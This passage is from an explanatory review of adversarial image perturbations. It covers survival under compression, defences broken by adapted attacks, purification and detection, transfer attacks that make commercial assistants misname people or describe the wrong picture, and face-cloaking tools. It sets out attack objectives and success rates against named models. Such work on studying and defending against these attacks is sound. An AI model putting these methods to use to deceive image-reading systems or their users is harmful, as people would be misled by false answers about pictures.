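| Repeated steps towards the least likely label | 17.9% | 9.7% | 13.7% | 27.8% |

Patterns made in a single step, the crudest method, survived best, just as they sometimes transfer better to other models than patterns made in ten steps. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that repeated steps produce subtler patterns, which printing and photographing destroy more easily. When the researchers picked only pictures that the network had misclassified with at least 80% confidence, survival at 16 grey levels rose to 94.9% for the single-step method but fell to 40.0% and 12.5% for the two repeated-step methods.

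These rates slightly overstate how well the perturbations survived, because printing and photographing also caused mistakes on unaltered pictures. In one test, accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 81.4% to 72.9%. In a separate test with 1,000 photographs, changes in brightness and contrast restored the correct label for less than 5% of the pictures altered by one or more untargeted sign steps. Blur, noise and JPEG compression could restore it for 80% to 90% of the pictures altered by repeated steps.

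### Preparing for changes in advance

Kurakin and colleagues made no effort to help their perturbations survive. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, included the expected changes in the calculation, a method they called expectation over transformation:

$$\max_{x'}\; \mathbb{E}_{T}\big[\log p_t(T(x'))\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{T}\big[d(T(x'),\, T(x))\big] < \varepsilon.$$

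Here $T$ is a random transformation, such as a rotation or a brightness change, $p_t$ is the probability of the target label, and $d$ measures the visible difference between the two transformed pictures. At each step, the attacker averages the gradient over several random transformations, as in the transfer attacks that use transformed copies.

"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" tested 1,000 altered ImageNet photographs, each under 1,000 random combinations of rescaling, rotation, shifting, brightness changes and noise. Inception v3 gave the randomly chosen target label 96.4% of the time. It gave the correct label 0.9% of the time, compared with 70.0% for the unaltered photographs. The paper also tested a 3D-printed plastic turtle with an altered surface pattern. In 100 photographs from different angles, the network labelled it "rifle" 82 times and recognised a turtle twice. Perturbations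 generally had to be larger to withstand a wider range of transformations.

Fixed processing is a weak defence because an attacker who knows both the compression step and the classifier can calculate a perturbation for the combination. An attacker who doesn't know the exact settings can average over a range of them. Lin and colleagues tested this on 126 photographs, with changes of up to 8 grey levels. Behind JPEG at quality 20, the model answered 66.9% of questions correctly when the perturbations had been prepared for qualities of 60 to 95. Adding a perturbation prepared for qualities of 10 to 95 lowered accuracy to 57.1%. At quality 50, the addition made almost no difference, with accuracy falling from 47.9% to 47.1%.

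### Simulated platforms

Much recent work on making perturbations survive upload comes from researchers who want to help people protect their photographs from face recognition or AI editing. Platforms re-encode uploads, and JPEG compression erases raw pixel noise. Newer methods therefore move the perturbation into frequencies that survive compression, as the survey *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026) describes.

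*MIRAGE* (2026) tests perturbations that make AI editing systems refuse to edit a picture. The researchers simulated changes to 48 photographs, including JPEG compression at quality 50, a screenshot, and the square crop that social media sites use for previews. The protection was least effective after the crop, but it still worked 72% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-Image.

Lin and colleagues simulated a website that shrinks a product photograph to half size, compresses it at quality 75 and enlarges it again. The altered photograph made the model choose the attacker's product on 37 of 60 pages without this processing and on 31 with it. The changes were as large as 64 grey levels, which is easy to see, and the researchers had designed some of them to withstand compression and rescaling.

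Smaller perturbations can also survive light compression. In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026), changes of 2 to 8 grey levels made AI-generated pictures pass as real. JPEG compression at quality 90 weakened the effect slightly, but the detectors generally still got the pictures wrong. Much heavier compression removes more of the perturbation. *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (2026) compressed pictures of faces to between 512 and 1,024 bytes, which is more than most services compress photographs. With standard formats, the smaller files kept much less of the perturbation, and JPEG 2000 removed the most in almost every case.

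All these tests simulated the processing, so they can't show what a particular platform does to an upload.

### Defences that hid the gradient

A service can also process pictures deliberately to remove perturbations. Many such defences looked strong at first because they made the attacker's gradient useless. Rounding, the simplest example, turns every number between 199.5 and 200.5 into 200, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and a gradient calculated through it is all zeros. The classifier may be as easy to fool as before, but an ordinary gradient attack can't find the pixel changes that would fool it.

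Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, identified three forms of this problem: missing or wrong gradients, gradients that change at random, and gradients that vanish or grow out of control in very long calculations. For the first, they ran the image through the real defence but used a smooth approximation of it to calculate gradients for the pixels. The simplest approximation assumes that the defence's output equals its input, which is roughly true of JPEG because a compressed photograph looks much like the original. For random defences, they averaged gradients over many random choices.

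"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Its attacks defeated six of those seven completely and one partly. The table compares four of the original claims with what remained after the attacks.

| Defence | Dataset | Claimed accuracy under attack | Accuracy under adapted attack |
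|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping, JPEG and other transformations | ImageNet | Over 60% for the strongest | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which cleans the picture with a generative model | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Thermometer encoding, which turns each value into a row of ones and zeros | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |

The two defences that worked as claimed both used adversarial training. The paper that proposed the random resizing defence considered an attack optimised over many random choices but dismissed it as computationally impossible.

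More recent results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a setup close to the running example, follow the same pattern. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) placed JPEG compression in front of the network and allowed changes of up to 8 grey levels. Accuracy was 70.3% without an attack and 60.8% when the attacker didn't know about the compression. It fell to 0.2% when the attacker trained a small network to imitate JPEG and used its gradient. JPEG would therefore probably protect the goldfish photograph from an attacker who didn't know about the compression, but not from one who accounted for it. Compression also lowers the network's accuracy on unattacked images by about 10 percentage points.

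One sign of obfuscated gradients is that attackers do better when they know less about the defense. Räber and colleagues found this with Hyperprior, a neural network that compresses pictures. On images compressed by Hyperprior, ResNet-50's accuracy was 78.7% against an attack that used Hyperprior's gradient, but only 27.2% against one that ignored the compression. Replacing the gradient with random numbers made almost no difference, so it contained almost no useful information.

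After 2018, more researchers tested their defences against attacks adapted to them, but often not thoroughly enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated thirteen published defences whose designers had already tried such attacks. No single method worked on all thirteen, and the team concluded that such tests can't be automated. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reviews defences and still lists adversarial training and certified methods as the ones that withstand adapted attacks, each with serious drawbacks.

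### Purification with diffusion models

Diffusion purification is the strongest recent form of cleaning. It uses a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise from pictures. The purifier adds enough random noise to mask the perturbation, and the model then rebuilds a clean picture for the classifier. More noise removes more of the perturbation but also more of the photograph, and the model has to generate the missing detail.

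Lin and colleagues compared purifiers with simpler processing in their web-shop test. The attacker altered one product photograph by up to 64 grey levels to try to make the model choose that product. The two columns on the right show how often the model chose correctly on 60 attacked pages.

| Defence | Accuracy lost on unaltered pages | Attacker unaware of the defence | Attacker aware of it |
|---|---|---|---|
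| JPEG at quality 60 | 3.0 points | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Random noise | 3.4 points | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Diffusion purifier | 3.0 points | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| The same purifier with more noise | 5.3 points | 89.2% | 80.8% |

The purifiers clearly did better, even against an attacker who knew about them. The last column may still overstate how well they work, because the attack has to calculate its gradient through random noise and the whole rebuilding process. A better attack could lower the figures.

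Purification can also erase details the model needs. Existing purifiers often shrink the picture to 256 by 256 pixels first, which lowered accuracy on questions about text in unaltered photographs by 35.7 percentage points. Purifying full-size pictures in overlapping tiles reduced the loss to 4.0 points. Some purifiers are also very slow. Räber and colleagues report that one takes over an hour to process 100 pictures, which ResNet-50 alone classifies in half a second.

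Stronger attacks have lowered the early estimates of how well purifiers work. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a test in which robust accuracy fell to 16.8% once the evaluators controlled the purifier's randomness. *TARO* (2026) reports 0.0% for two standard purifiers on CIFAR-10 under DiffBreak, an attack that makes broad, smooth changes. DiffBreak limits the visible difference instead of the change per pixel, so this result isn't comparable with results for a per-pixel limit of 8/255. The paper's own purifier held up much better, but its designers chose and ran the attacks.

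Räber and colleagues argue that purification works because it produces realistic pictures. As a faster alternative, they tested CRDR, a compression network that fills in plausible detail. With CRDR in front, ResNet-50 labelled 61.7% of unaltered photographs correctly. Under the best attack at 8/255, its accuracy was 21.2% with CRDR and 0.2% with JPEG compression instead. But most of their attacks took only ten steps, and in a smaller test, increasing the steps from 10 to 400 lowered accuracy with CRDR from 24.4% to 6.5%. Adding CRDR to networks that were already robust made all of them less accurate.

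### Detecting altered pictures

A service could instead refuse suspicious photographs, using a detector that checks each one separately, unlike query monitoring, which looks for a series of similar uploads. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such detectors from seven papers. Even when the attacker didn't know about the detector, six were much less effective than their designers had believed. When the attacker did know, all ten failed. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

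One detector examined the inner layers of a CIFAR-10 network and caught 99% of pictures altered by simple attacks. Against the stronger Carlini–Wagner attack, it caught 81% but also flagged 28% of unaltered pictures. Carlini and Wagner then searched for pictures that fooled both the classifier and the detector. This increased the average L2 size of the perturbation from 0.169 to 0.227, which was still too small to see. Another detector worked on MNIST, but only because attacks had slightly changed the borders of the digit images, which are nearly always pure black. On CIFAR-10, this difference between altered and unaltered pictures disappeared.

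*A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2019) describes a detector that uses two tests meant to be hard for an altered picture to pass together. An ordinary photograph usually keeps its label when random noise is added, but a few gradient steps can change it. Altered pictures that lie just across a boundary tend to fail the noise test, while those pushed further in need more gradient steps to change. The researchers attacked their own detector on ImageNet with full knowledge of how it worked, using changes of up to about 25 grey levels. It caught at least 49% of altered pictures while flagging 20% of ordinary ones. An earlier detector, Feature Squeezing, caught almost none under the same conditions.

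That is progress, but a false alarm rate of 20% is far too high for most services. If 10 of 10,000 uploads were altered, the detector would catch about five of them and wrongly flag about 2,000 ordinary photographs. It also took about five seconds to check each unaltered picture.

Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, built a much faster detector that needs no access to the classifier. It compares the picture's CLIP embedding with those of ten phrases, such as "An image with corrupted pixels", and combines the ten similarities into one score. Setting it up takes only 200 unaltered pictures. The researchers tested seven attacks on four classifiers, using Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, and StreetSurfaceVis, which has street photographs in five classes of road surface. The budget was 8/255 for the attacks that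 take one.

The table gives the chance, in percent, that a randomly chosen altered picture scores higher than a randomly chosen unaltered one. Guessing would give 50. The paper does not report a detection rate at a fixed rate of false alarms.

| Attack | Wide ResNet | ResNet-34 | DeiT-Small | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sign step | 99.6 | 94.7 | 99.2 | 93.8 |
| Repeated sign steps | 99.4 | 96.3 | 97.8 | 83.2 |
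| Projected gradient descent | 99.7 | 98.0 | 98.2 | 95.4 |
| AutoAttack | 99.8 | 96.8 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Square Attack | 93.6 | 95.6 | 97.8 | 98.2 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 78.0 | 86.3 | 77.3 | 62.8 |
| DeepFool | 77.6 | 85.6 | 78.6 | 63.5 |

The detector was weakest against Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool, which search for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. Krakover and colleagues found that these perturbations follow the edges in the picture, while the others look more like noise, to which CLIP is sensitive. They chose the phrases and the method of combining them based on performance on validation pictures. The DeiT-Small results in the main comparison are identical to the validation results, so they may be too favourable.

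The tests used only attacks aimed at the classifier, so the figures show how well the detector works against attackers who don't know it is there. CLIP's parameters are public, so an attacker who knows about the detector could also calculate the gradient of the detection score and look for a picture that fools both the classifier and the detector, as Carlini and Wagner did with earlier detectors in 2017.

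## Do small perturbations still fool commercial systems?

Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are multimodal large language models (MLLMs), which answer questions about a photograph in sentences instead of picking a label from a fixed list. The companies keep the models' parameters private, so attackers usually design pixel changes on public models and rely on them to transfer. In several studies from 2026 this worked on most of the assistants, though often with changes of up to 16 grey levels. The success rates depend heavily on how the researchers judged the answers.

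### Moving one picture's embedding towards another

In most of these systems, a language model writes the answer from the embeddings of an image encoder, often one trained like CLIP. If a perturbation moved the embedding of the goldfish photograph close to that of a bus photograph, the language model would describe a bus, even though a person would still see a goldfish.

Without a list of labels, the attacker has no class score to raise or lower. Instead, the attacker picks a second picture, the target $x_t$, and makes the altered photograph resemble it in the eyes of several public encoders. The objective in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* is

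$$\max_{x'} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \cos\big(f_i(x'),\, f_i(x_t)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon,$$

where $x$ is the original photograph, $x'$ is the altered one, and each $f_i$ is an image encoder that the attacker can inspect. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In a made-up example with embeddings of only two numbers, the goldfish is at (1, 0) and the bus at (0, 1), so their cosine is 0. A perturbation that moves the goldfish photograph to (0.6, 0.8) gives it a cosine of 0.8 with the bus and only 0.6 with its original self.

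The attack runs ordinary projected gradient descent, with random transformations of the picture, for 15,000 steps on several public CLIP encoders. Each pixel value can usually change by at most 8/255 of its full range. The target can also be a phrase, because CLIP can compare phrases with pictures.

This works surprisingly well, given how badly targeted attacks transferred between classifiers. The surrogates probably resemble the encoders inside the assistants, but outsiders can't check because the companies don't publish those encoders. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* suggests that the perturbations carry features that many encoders recognise. When the researchers started from random pixels and optimised them towards a phrase about a well-known man smoking, the result contained legible pieces of the words and a figure that looked like him.

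Using several surrogates also makes attacks much more successful. Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, calculated perturbations on three CLIP encoders and tested them on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The assistants described the target picture in about 57% of cases on average, compared with 14% when a single encoder was the surrogate.

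### Naming the wrong person

The recognition test in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* used photographs of ten public figures, including Beyoncé, Jackie Chan and Taylor Swift. The researchers made 90 pictures by altering each person's photograph towards each of the other nine people, with changes of at most 8 grey levels. They then asked four commercial models to name the person. They left out GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which declined to identify people in photographs.

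| Model | Named the chosen person | Failed to name the true person |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 | 54.4% | 95.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 48.9% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.2% | 84.4% |

Hiding an identity is much easier than replacing it with a chosen one. The last column may overstate the effect, because it counts every answer without the right name, including any for photographs the model wouldn't have recognised unaltered. The middle column is more reliable, because a model is unlikely to give one particular wrong name by accident.

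The models almost never named the chosen person at a budget of 4 grey levels, and they did so much more often at 16 than at 8. At 8 levels, the changes were barely noticeable in some pictures but easier to see in others, especially at high resolution. The attack worked better when both people were the same gender. When the researchers altered photographs of men to make the models name women, the success rate was only 23%. The test used just ten people, though, so differences in pose or camera angle could explain some of that gap.

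Showing a model the original beside the altered version doesn't necessarily expose the attack. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 an AI-generated picture of a woman and a copy altered to make models identify a man, and it described two people of different genders. Grok 4.2 and ChatGPT made the same mistake. When asked which picture had been manipulated, all three models picked the right one because of its visible noise, but they didn't connect it with the original. Reverse image search may not help either, as Google's returned results about Elon Musk for an altered photograph of Donald Trump.

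Prominent text makes the attack harder, because these models read text well. In screenshots of news articles, altering only the photograph failed on every model, but altering the whole screenshot, including the words, could work. One article named its subject, a South Korean actor, in the headline, and five of six models still gave the name of the attacker's target every time when the whole screenshot was altered. The attack failed when the question directed the model to the text, for example by asking what the article reported about the person. Pictures of packaging with large lettering needed changes of up to 32 grey levels. A long answer can also reveal the attack by mentioning details that the user can't see in the picture.

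The researchers hand-picked the pictures for their individual demonstrations, so those examples don't show how often the attack would work on other photographs. The 90 pairings are better evidence because they cover every combination of the ten people, although all ten are famous. Filters that screen pictures for prohibited content rely on the same kind of perception, so perturbations can also affect them.

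### Describing the wrong picture

Jia, Qin and colleagues ran a larger test, published in October 2026 as *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, on pictures much like the one in the running case. They paired 1,000 photographs of 224 by 224 pixels with randomly chosen target pictures, altered each photograph by up to 16 grey levels, and asked the assistants to describe the result in no more than 25 words. An attack succeeded if the description was similar enough to the assistant's description of the target.

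The method matches the altered photograph to the target both as a whole and in its details. To match the details, it sorts the patch embeddings of each picture into ten groups and pulls similar groups together. At each step it also averages the gradient over copies with different brightness and colour balance. The surrogates were three CLIP encoders and two other public models.

In August 2026 they tested five new commercial models. The table shows the results for their method and for MPCAttack, the best earlier attack in their comparison.

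| Model | MPCAttack | New method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |
| Average | 45.2% | 66.7% |

Against six slightly older commercial models, the new method succeeded 75.0% of the time on average, including 69.6% for GPT-5.5, 82.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 77.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The GPT-5.6 models were somewhat harder to attack than GPT-5.5, and Claude Opus 5 was harder than Claude Opus 4.8, but Gemini 3.7 Flash was slightly easier than Gemini 3.5 Flash. These results show little sign of a general improvement in robustness, although the GPT-5.6 models did resist the earlier attack well.

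The August figures are also the fairer test of the method, because Jia and colleagues had chosen its settings by testing them on the six older models with 100 pairs of pictures. The average success rate on those pairs was 85.5%, about 10 points higher than on the full 1,000. Part of that difference may be chance, and part may come from tuning the settings on the same pairs. Results from only 100 pairs have a wide margin of error.

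On the six older models, the original and the target were hardly more alike in successful attacks than in failed ones, with average CLIP similarities of 0.475 and 0.466. By this measure, an attacker doesn't seem to need a target that resembles the photograph. The goldfish could be misclassified as a kite or a bus about as easily as another fish.

Letting a model reason before it answers doesn't help much. Yuan and colleagues tested three assistants with reasoning off and then on. Their attack's success rate went from 44.5% to 46.1% on GPT-5.4, from 76.8% to 74.0% on Claude Opus 4.6, and from 50.8% to 51.0% on Gemini 3 Flash. This makes sense if the error happens in the image encoder, because the model then reasons from a faulty encoding of the picture.

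Processing the picture first can weaken an attack, but how much depends on the method. In the 100-pair test by Jia and colleagues, JPEG compression at quality 75 lowered the average success rate only from 85.5% to 80.3%, while a filter that replaces each pixel with the median of its 3 by 3 neighbourhood lowered it to 60.5%. Yuan and colleagues got a much bigger drop with a very light blur, in which each pixel keeps about 62% of its own value and takes the rest from its neighbours. Their attack then succeeded on 3% of pictures with GPT-5.4, 22% with Gemini 3 Flash and 29% with Claude Opus 4.6. However, they hadn't adapted the attack to the blur.

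### When does a description count as wrong?

These studies use another language model, GPT-4o, to judge how closely two descriptions match, because descriptions can match partially, whereas a classifier's label either changes or doesn't. The assistant describes both the altered photograph and the target picture, and GPT-4o rates the similarity of the two texts from 0 to 1. Under the instructions used by Jia and colleagues, a score of 1.0 is only for texts that are nearly identical in meaning, 0.5 to 0.7 is for the same subject with missing details or a different perspective, and 0.3 to 0.5 is for texts that share only a general theme.

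This measure can be too strict or too generous. If the assistant described the altered goldfish as "a red kite" when the target was a bus, the attack would count as a failure, even though the description would be wrong. The judge is also instructed not to penalise extra information that doesn't contradict the other text, so a description of a goldfish next to a bus might count as a success, even though the assistant had recognised the fish.

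The choice of threshold greatly changes the results. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, report success rates of up to 97% at a threshold of 0.3. Their attack first covers parts of the photograph with grey squares and asks an assistant about each version, to find which parts most affect its answers. It then concentrates the perturbation on those parts. The table shows how the success rates in two studies fall as the threshold rises. A dash means the researchers didn't report that threshold.

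| Study and model | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, GPT-5.4 | 75.4% | 44.5% | 26.8% | – | 3.8% |
| Yuan and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 76.8% | 58.5% | – | 12.1% |
| Yuan and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash | 84.4% | 50.8% | 32.5% | – | 4.0% |
| Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, GPT-5 | 97.0% | 69.0% | 45.0% | 28.0% | – |
| Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 85.0% | 59.0% | 40.0% | 29.0% | – |
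| Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.0% | 31.0% | 11.0% | 7.0% | – |

A threshold of 0.9 is too strict for most purposes, since two accurate descriptions of the same photograph might not reach it. It is less clear that 0.3 is too lenient. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy had three people judge whether each of 300 answers matched the target, without seeing the automatic verdict. The attack succeeded 77.7% of the time by majority vote and 79.3% by the 0.3 rule, and the two methods agreed on 93.7% of the answers. A threshold of 0.5 would probably have rejected many of the 300 answers that people accepted.

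But the lenient threshold can also be badly misleading. Yuan and colleagues included four older attacks that succeeded on at most 9% of pictures with the commercial models, even at 0.3. On Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the same attacks succeeded on 54% to 68% of pictures at 0.3, but only 9% to 16% at 0.5. Since these attacks fail nearly everywhere else, the judge was probably giving scores just above 0.3 to many descriptions that had little to do with the target.

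Attack success can also be measured by counting keywords. Using a version of the attack that needs no queries to the victim model, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy found at least one of three keywords for the target in 88% of GPT-5's descriptions, but all three in only 19%. The assistants often described the target's main subject but missed the rest, which would explain why success rates fall so steeply at higher thresholds.

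Different teams can get similar results when they use the same threshold. For an earlier method called M-Attack, Yuan and colleagues report a success rate of 42.1% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a threshold of 0.5, and Jia and colleagues report 42.5%. But at the easier threshold of 0.3, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report only 9% for the same method and model, while Yuan and colleagues found 77.0%. All three studies used a budget of 16/255, and the gap is too large to be explained by chance in a sample of 100 pictures. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy probably ran M-Attack differently, so their claim to beat older methods by 44 points or more on Claude is doubtful.

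The budget matters as much as the threshold. Yuan and colleagues measured average success on three assistants with a threshold of 0.5. It rose from 4.0% at a budget of 4 grey levels to 28.3% at 8, 60.0% at 16 and 80.0% at 32. The claim that perturbations fool today's assistants most of the time therefore applies to changes of about 16 levels, which is twice the usual budget for CIFAR-10 and four times the usual one for robust ImageNet classifiers. In the main test by Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, a typical colour value changed by about 8 levels. None of these three teams tested whether people noticed the changes.

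### Altering one's own photographs

Some people perturb their photographs to protect themselves from face recognition. A company can collect someone's photographs from the web, compute an embedding for each face, and later match a new photograph to the most similar face on file. *Fawkes* (2020), by Shan, Wenger and colleagues, introduced a free tool that people can run on their photographs before posting them. It moves the embedding of the face towards that of a different person. A company that collects the altered photographs learns the wrong embedding for the user and should then fail to recognise the user in an unaltered photograph.

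Here, unlike in the usual attack, the company stores the altered pictures, and its system then misidentifies an unaltered one. Shan and colleagues reported protection rates of at least 95%, or at least 80% when the company also had some unaltered photographs of the person. The protection worked every time in their tests against commercial face recognition services.

*LowKey* (Cherepanova, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) pushes a photograph's embedding away from its original value instead of towards another person's, using several face recognition models as surrogates. Cherepanova and colleagues reported that it reduced the accuracy of Amazon's and Microsoft's services to below 1%.

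Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) argued in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* that such protection doesn't last. Once a company has collected an altered photograph, the person who posted it can't change that copy, but the company can still change its model. They showed that newer models could nullify the protection of old pictures, so the company can simply wait for one. Or it can run the public tool on its own photographs and train a model to recognize faces despite the changes, much as in adversarial training.

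An improved version of the tool would protect only photographs posted after its release. The objection is therefore very strong for anyone who wants to stay unrecognised for years, however well a tool works at first. The 2020 and 2021 tests against commercial services used the models of that time, so they don't show whether those photographs are still protected.

### Do real attackers use such perturbations?

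Sceptics accept that small perturbations work but doubt that attackers need them. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues reviewed the security scenarios that papers commonly cite and found no convincing one in which the altered input had to be indistinguishable from the original. For example, someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or cover it up. An attacker who can change a picture as much as needed has no reason to limit the changes to 8 grey levels.

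*"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) compares the research with what security companies encounter. One case study concerns a detector that uses appearance to recognise phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. The pages it had difficulty recognising used simple tricks, such as cropping or blurring the company's logo.

MITRE ATLAS, the American non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes a case in which Microsoft's own security testers used an automated system that kept altering a picture until a new Microsoft product misclassified it. This shows that the technique can work on a commercial product, but the test was authorised. In another case, two people in China fraudulently obtained about $77 million from a tax system protected by face recognition. They bought photographs of other people's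 faces, turned them into videos and fed these to the system in place of the phone's camera image. They did not need small perturbations, because no person was checking the pictures.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* accepts much of this criticism of earlier work, and cites a 2021 talk by Florian Tramèr, one of its four authors, on whether this kind of research matters. But the paper argues that assistants have changed the situation. When someone posts a picture on a social network and another user asks an assistant about it, the user and the assistant receive the same picture. An obvious alteration would give the user a reason to distrust the answer, but if the change is invisible, the user may believe a confident answer about something that isn't in the picture.

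This is a good reply to Gilmer and colleagues, because it describes a case where the change must escape notice. It also makes the modest success rates less reassuring. An attacker can test altered pictures on a private account and post only one that works, so a method that succeeds on a quarter of pictures may be good enough. The reply is less convincing against Apruzzese and colleagues, because someone who wants to mislead people online can still write a false caption or use a picture from another event without any calculation.

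There is also little evidence that attackers use these perturbations in practice. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* suggests that real attacks may start to appear, but reports none. The lack of known cases is weak evidence either way, because people don't notice a successful perturbation, and a strange answer from an assistant can look like an ordinary mistake. The researchers reported their findings to xAI, the company behind Grok, in February 2026 and offered to wait two months before publishing, but received no response.
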